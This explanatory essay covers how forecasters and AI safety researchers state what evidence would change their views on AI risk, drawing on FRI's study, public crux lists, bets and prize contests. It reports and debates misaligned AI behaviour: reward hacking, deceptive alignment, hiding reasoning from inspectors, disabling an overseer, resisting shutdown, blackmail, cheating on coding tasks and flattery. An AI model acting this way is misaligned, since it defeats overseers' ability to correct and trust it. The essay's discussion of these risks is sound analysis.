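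A yes could come at any time, but a no can't be final until the end of 2030. Yael should still become slightly less worried with each year that passes without a finding. The two of them may also disagree about what counts as a yes. The criteria require tests in real conditions or close simulations, but let the evaluators decide how well a model has to perform. One reader wondered whether a model would qualify by renting computers from several providers and restarting its copies whenever one was shut down, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. A sceptic called James also doubted that a yes would mean much, because the models might only just pass and people would respond with stronger safeguards.

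The concerned participants also disagreed among themselves. Some thought a yes would be bad news because it would mean dangerous AI was closer. Others thought it would be mildly good news because it would show that evaluators could catch these abilities in time.

Some questions would push the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their forecasts and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both expected that the researchers would not halve their forecasts, so FRI's measure of their disagreement was expected to grow by about 10%.

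### Why the gap stayed open

Misunderstanding is probably not the main reason the two groups still disagreed. At the end of the project, FRI asked participants for the best arguments on each side, and both groups gave similar lists. Sceptics could explain why many goals might lead an AI to seek power, and concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be difficult. As Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, people can summarize an argument without appreciating its force, but these participants had far more time to consider the arguments than most people who argue about AI.

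Part of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. When FRI asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including huge loss of life and very low wellbeing, the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. For the period before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, though the ratio between them is still far smaller than for existential catastrophe. A question that resolves by 2030 can provide little evidence about a danger that sceptics mostly expect after 2100.

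The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to list the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied their probabilities to get a small number. Concerned participants did the same with the steps that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and also got a small number. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. This resembles Tyre's point that an underlying assumption can determine which evidence matters. Few of FRI's questions could test such an assumption, although they could reveal it.

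The importance of peers is harder to interpret. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This could be conformity, and one sceptic did double a forecast during the project only because most of the others had given higher numbers. But Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind among their peers as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. That would be reasonable, but the crux is unhelpful because a superforecaster who would be persuaded by other superforecasters hasn't said what would persuade any of them, and someone has to change their mind first for another reason.

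Better questions might have narrowed the dispute further. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, yet a question about published demonstrations of this had no value to the median participant in either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce. Participants also pictured different events when they read the same question. If the question was about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned participant might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that met the criteria on a technicality.

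The answers were also unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below their original forecast. And although concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, some lowered theirs substantially when politicians began to take an interest. People made the same kinds of error in predicting their reactions to paintings and to Trump's conviction, and here the errors affect every VOI and VOD figure.

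Rosenberg and colleagues add that no single question was likely to remove much of a disagreement this large, because if one could, the two sides would probably disagree less already. For example, if someone convinced the median sceptic that the METR finding was 25% likely instead of 1%, without changing what the sceptic would conclude from it, the sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Even if the sceptic thought catastrophe was impossible without such a finding, the forecast would only rise to 2.5%. The rest of the gap to the other side's 25% is disagreement about what the finding would mean. Several questions together might account for more of the disagreement, as Lewis would expect because he thinks single cruxes are rare, but FRI didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of answers.

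## What people in alignment debates said would move them, and what followed

Outside FRI's study, people in AI safety have volunteered their cruxes in public, and in some cases enough time has passed to see what followed.

### Two lists of cruxes

In January 2020 Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, gave a talk at Stanford about why he worked on AI safety. He wanted to give the argument that had persuaded him, whether or not it should persuade anyone else. The argument had five cruxes, and he gave his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

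| Crux | Confidence | Could anyone check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI would make a huge difference to a world like this one | 95% | Partly, from what AI costs to run |
| It could well come within 50 years, before anything else as disruptive | 60% | Yes, but perhaps not until 2070 |
| People can do useful safety work on it in advance | 70% | Hardly |
| AGI developers will use good alignment methods if they have them | 70% | Once such a method exists |
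| His own research is the useful kind | 50% | Not by his audience |

Shlegeris said he would rethink his life plans if he learned that AGI was more than 50 years away. He would give AI safety a lower priority if he expected people to scan human brains and run them on computers before then. He added that the first condition leaves out cost, since a machine that can do a person's thinking would change very little at $500,000 an hour but almost everything at $10 an hour.

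He had the most trouble with the third crux, because he couldn't think of a clear case of someone usefully solving a technical problem 20 years before it arose. The closest example was encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and he suspected that cryptographers had worked on it because they enjoyed it. So he argued from easier versions of the problem. He said that if nobody knows how to do good safely with an infinitely fast computer, aligning real machine learning systems must be at least as hard, and people can start on the easier problem now. He could offer even less for the fifth crux, because MIRI kept most of its research private and he largely trusted the judgment of Nate Soares, who ran it.

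Shlegeris's five numbers multiply to about 14%, which he noted afterwards was lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work. If the cruxes were strict in Lewis's sense, 14% would be the most confidence he could have in the whole argument. So either some of his numbers were too low, or he would still have seen some point in the work even if he had stopped believing one of the cruxes.

He also described a change in his views that had not led him to change jobs. He had once chosen MIRI over working for Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, partly because two of the three people he considered much smarter than himself were at MIRI. By 2020 he had moved towards Christiano's views in many ways, but he stayed because his programming skills suited MIRI better, a reason that was not among his five cruxes.

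Christiano later took part in a similar exercise. In December 2022, while at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he had a day-long online discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour was pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and the two tried to find where they disagreed.

Christiano and Alfour made different predictions about alignment's share of total investment, but spending figures couldn't settle the question until they agreed on what counted as alignment work. Christiano expected 5% to 50%, depending on how severe the risks looked, and Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano guessed that Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment work. Alfour agreed, and thought it would be hard to tell real alignment work from public relations.

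A second crux was whether researchers can study the dangerous failures while AI is still too weak to do much harm. Christiano was almost certain that they could do this for reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. He thought the chance was better than even for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later, if that problem arises at all. Laboratories can test much of this. For example, if a safety method depends on understanding what happens inside a model, researchers can try to do that with today's models.

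Alfour expected methods that worked in the laboratory to fail outside it. A model that could keep notes on the internet might store part of its reasoning there, where researchers inspecting the neural network would miss it. Christiano asked whether models would gain this ability only at about the time they became able to cause a catastrophe. The timing matters because if the ability came earlier, people could observe it and adapt.

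Alfour's deepest worry was that a well-aligned model would become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned. They agreed in principle that a model with only pencil and paper could end up deliberately disempowering everyone, even if the plan was not represented anywhere inside the model. It is hard to think of a test for this, because inspecting the model would reveal nothing wrong.

They also disagreed about what would frighten AI companies into slowing down. Christiano described an experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats. He thought the leading companies would be persuaded if the AI behaved well until it was smart enough to disable the overseer, and then did so with no earlier failed attempts. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would impress anyone, and expected a real AI not to try anything until it thought it had enough power to succeed. Somebody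 can run Christiano's experiment and see how companies react, but if Alfour is right about real AI systems, the first clear evidence would come too late to act on.

The published summary reports no change in either man's overall view, but the discussion did correct Alfour's understanding of Christiano's plan for using AI to supervise AI. Alfour had wondered how the supervisor would learn the supervised system's techniques, and Christiano explained that both would learn from the same data.

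### When the question is an accusation

Critics of the most pessimistic writers on AI say that no evidence could change those writers' minds. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics published the essay through their company, Mechanize, which builds AI, so they have a commercial interest in the book being wrong.

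Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and that once powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems that people can already study, rather than demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour in chatbots reveals little about what the systems want, because companies train them to seem friendly. Their critics, who call the book's approach "more theology than science", compare this reply to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

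The essay argues both that the book's theory is unfalsifiable and that the evidence goes against it. Barnett and colleagues consider the theory's most natural prediction to be that AI systems will plot to kill everyone, and people rarely if ever catch them doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Their critics answer that these vices are human, while the theory predicts alien ones. If the critics are right, the theory makes predictions that are failing, so it can't also be unfalsifiable.

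The underlying dispute is probably about how much friendly behaviour should count as evidence. Suppose an AI with alien goals would behave well in 95% of tests because of its training, and an AI with decent goals would do so in 99%. Someone who starts at even odds would lower their probability of alien goals only to 49% after one good result, but raise it to 83% after one bad result. After 20 independent good results and no bad ones, it should be about 30%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on whether millions of friendly conversations count as millions of independent tests or, since they all result from the same training, as something closer to one.

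Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum defended the book. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, argued that AI systems may not try to take over unless they know they can, which would explain why nobody has caught them trying. S.K. also thought that Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphors hurts the reception of his arguments but doesn't make them irrelevant. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that it insisted on empirical evidence as if theoretical arguments needed no answer. Another defender agreed that companies are getting better at aligning weak models, but denied that this helps much with the first model strong enough to win a fight.

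The best reply to the general charge compares AI to a fire in a house with a dog inside. Two people agree that the fire will grow, but one says it will kill the dog and the other says the dog will somehow survive. Their predictions are the same until almost the end, so neither can refute the other before then. If that is a fault, both views share it.

Philosophers of science have long used astronomy to show that a good theory can survive observations that seem to refute it. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They proposed another unseen planet when Mercury strayed, but it did not exist, and explaining the orbit required Einstein's theory of gravity. An astronomer in 1840 might have been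 unable to name any planetary motion that would make him give up Newton's theory, because he could always suppose another unseen body. That would have been a poor reason to reject the theory, which had a long record of successful predictions.

Someone who can't say what would refute their view may still be right, so it is more revealing to ask whether they have predicted anything that their opponents did not. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would get them to act friendly. The defender who gave the burning-house example answers that pessimists predicted better than the many people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes or expected it to be a passive tool. But plenty of optimists also expected capable, agent-like AI. That record supports the pessimists' forecasts of what AI would be able to do, but gives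 little support to their claim that it will kill everyone.

Another comment in these debates identifies what seems to be the real weakness, which is being very confident of a claim that is hard to check. The difficulty may not be the fault of the person making the claim, but it should limit their confidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is open to this criticism because its title is so confident, whatever the merits of its arguments.

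### A bet and two sets of prizes

Yudkowsky has also made a prediction that anyone could check. In late 2021 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms of their bet and, unusually, what he would conclude if he lost.

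Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation, not money. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally and applied this scoring strictly would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there wasn't one. Christiano thought it reasonable to shift trust much less than that, because neither had studied the question carefully.

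If AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI advances very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. He would also take the win as some support for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He didn't say what he would conclude from four years without a gold medal. But he gave gold an 8% chance, so by the rule about expected revisions, he should have ended up at about 24% for transformative AI by 2040 and 28% for a hard takeoff.

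Yudkowsky's comment under the post contains no such list. He stressed that they reached this bet only after he had named several other events that he thought fit Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the end of the world. He didn't expect any bet to be decisive: "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

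In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). After some discussion of whether this met the terms of the bet, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. But no system solved the hardest problem that year, and Christiano had said beforehand that winning gold only in some years, without solving the hardest problems, would shift his view in the same direction but by less. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result showed little new, because earlier models could already solve easy and medium problems from elite contests. If so, anyone following the field should have made much of this shift in their views before the medal.

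Neither man reported revised probabilities in the discussion under the post. One reader wrote that by the time the result came, they had lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement. Christiano had warned that the bet tested little more than an intuition about a field he had never worked in. The bet's narrow scope made it clear but also limited what anyone could learn from it.

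In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered money to anyone who could change its mind. It published three probabilities held by its leader, Nick Beckstead, and promised $500,000 for an analysis that moved any of them far enough.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Prize for moving it to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
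| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control leads to extinction or something comparably bad | 15% | 7% or 35% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving the first or third of these below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead asked for arguments but admitted he didn't know which would work. He would probably change his estimates if someone convinced him that the premises of a risk estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith deserved very different probabilities. He also thought he could be persuaded if a group of technical experts reached quite different conclusions and explained why. Beckstead was willing to pay $1.5 million to be proved wrong, so his "We don't know" is another reason not to assume that someone who has no answer to the question is dogmatic.

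An obvious weakness of the design was that the fund would decide whether it had changed its own mind. Because entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk, the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries and award smaller prizes if it disagreed with the fund. A critic also found it odd to spend so much on changing one person's views when an argument should persuade many people. The design was never properly tested, because FTX went bankrupt before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

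Open Philanthropy had welcomed the competition and launched its own in March 2023. Its contest rewarded new considerations that could affect its views, but the prizes did not depend on changing anyone's probabilities. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six prizes totaling $225,000. At least three of the winners argued against common reasons for alarm. One put the chance of deceptive alignment by default at less than 1%. Another disputed an argument from evolution similar to the one Barnett and colleagues later criticized.

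The judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and they thought another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Schukraft gives no probabilities from before or after the contest, so an outsider can't tell whether it changed the judges' minds. He does say that the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI was the 2022 forecasting tournament, which wasn't a contest entry. FRI received a separate $75,000 for it.

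### Forecasts that events overtook

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score participants' forecasts on 38 of that tournament's 172 questions, including four about AI progress. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
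| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it badly. Christiano's 8% for the olympiad was close to the experts' figure. But these four questions all depend on how fast AI improves, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, for example, and the experts were further off on the price of clean hydrogen.

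FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that people who missed the progress in AI must also be wrong about its dangers.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive do seem to have moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's spring 2026 survey of a newer panel of experts and superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The superforecasters'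 two medians together suggest roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2047.

In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters had given AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, but they used a more demanding definition, which required AI to replace all human labour or transform the world as much as if it had. The same people gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. Because the answers depended so much on wording and the 2026 panel was different, nobody can say exactly how far opinion shifted.

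FRI made a cleaner comparison by asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters the same question in summer 2025 and again nine months later. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point.

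These are forecasts of how capable and important AI will be, and someone can raise them without becoming more afraid of AI. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive overall.

There is less evidence on the danger itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the tournament's median AI expert in 2022 gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert on a newer panel put the chance of a similar catastrophe at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% of 2022, even though AI became more capable in between. That doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the people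 were different and the new figures depend on a scenario. FRI's summary gives no matching figures for superforecasters, so we can't tell from it whether the group that most underestimated AI has changed its view of the risk.

Faster progress alone probably would not have moved the superforecasters very far. In 2022 FRI asked them to suppose that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of human extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%, still below the experts' 3% without that assumption. The 2026 experts' estimates also imply a limited effect. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who raised their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 30% would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 2.8% to 4.4%.
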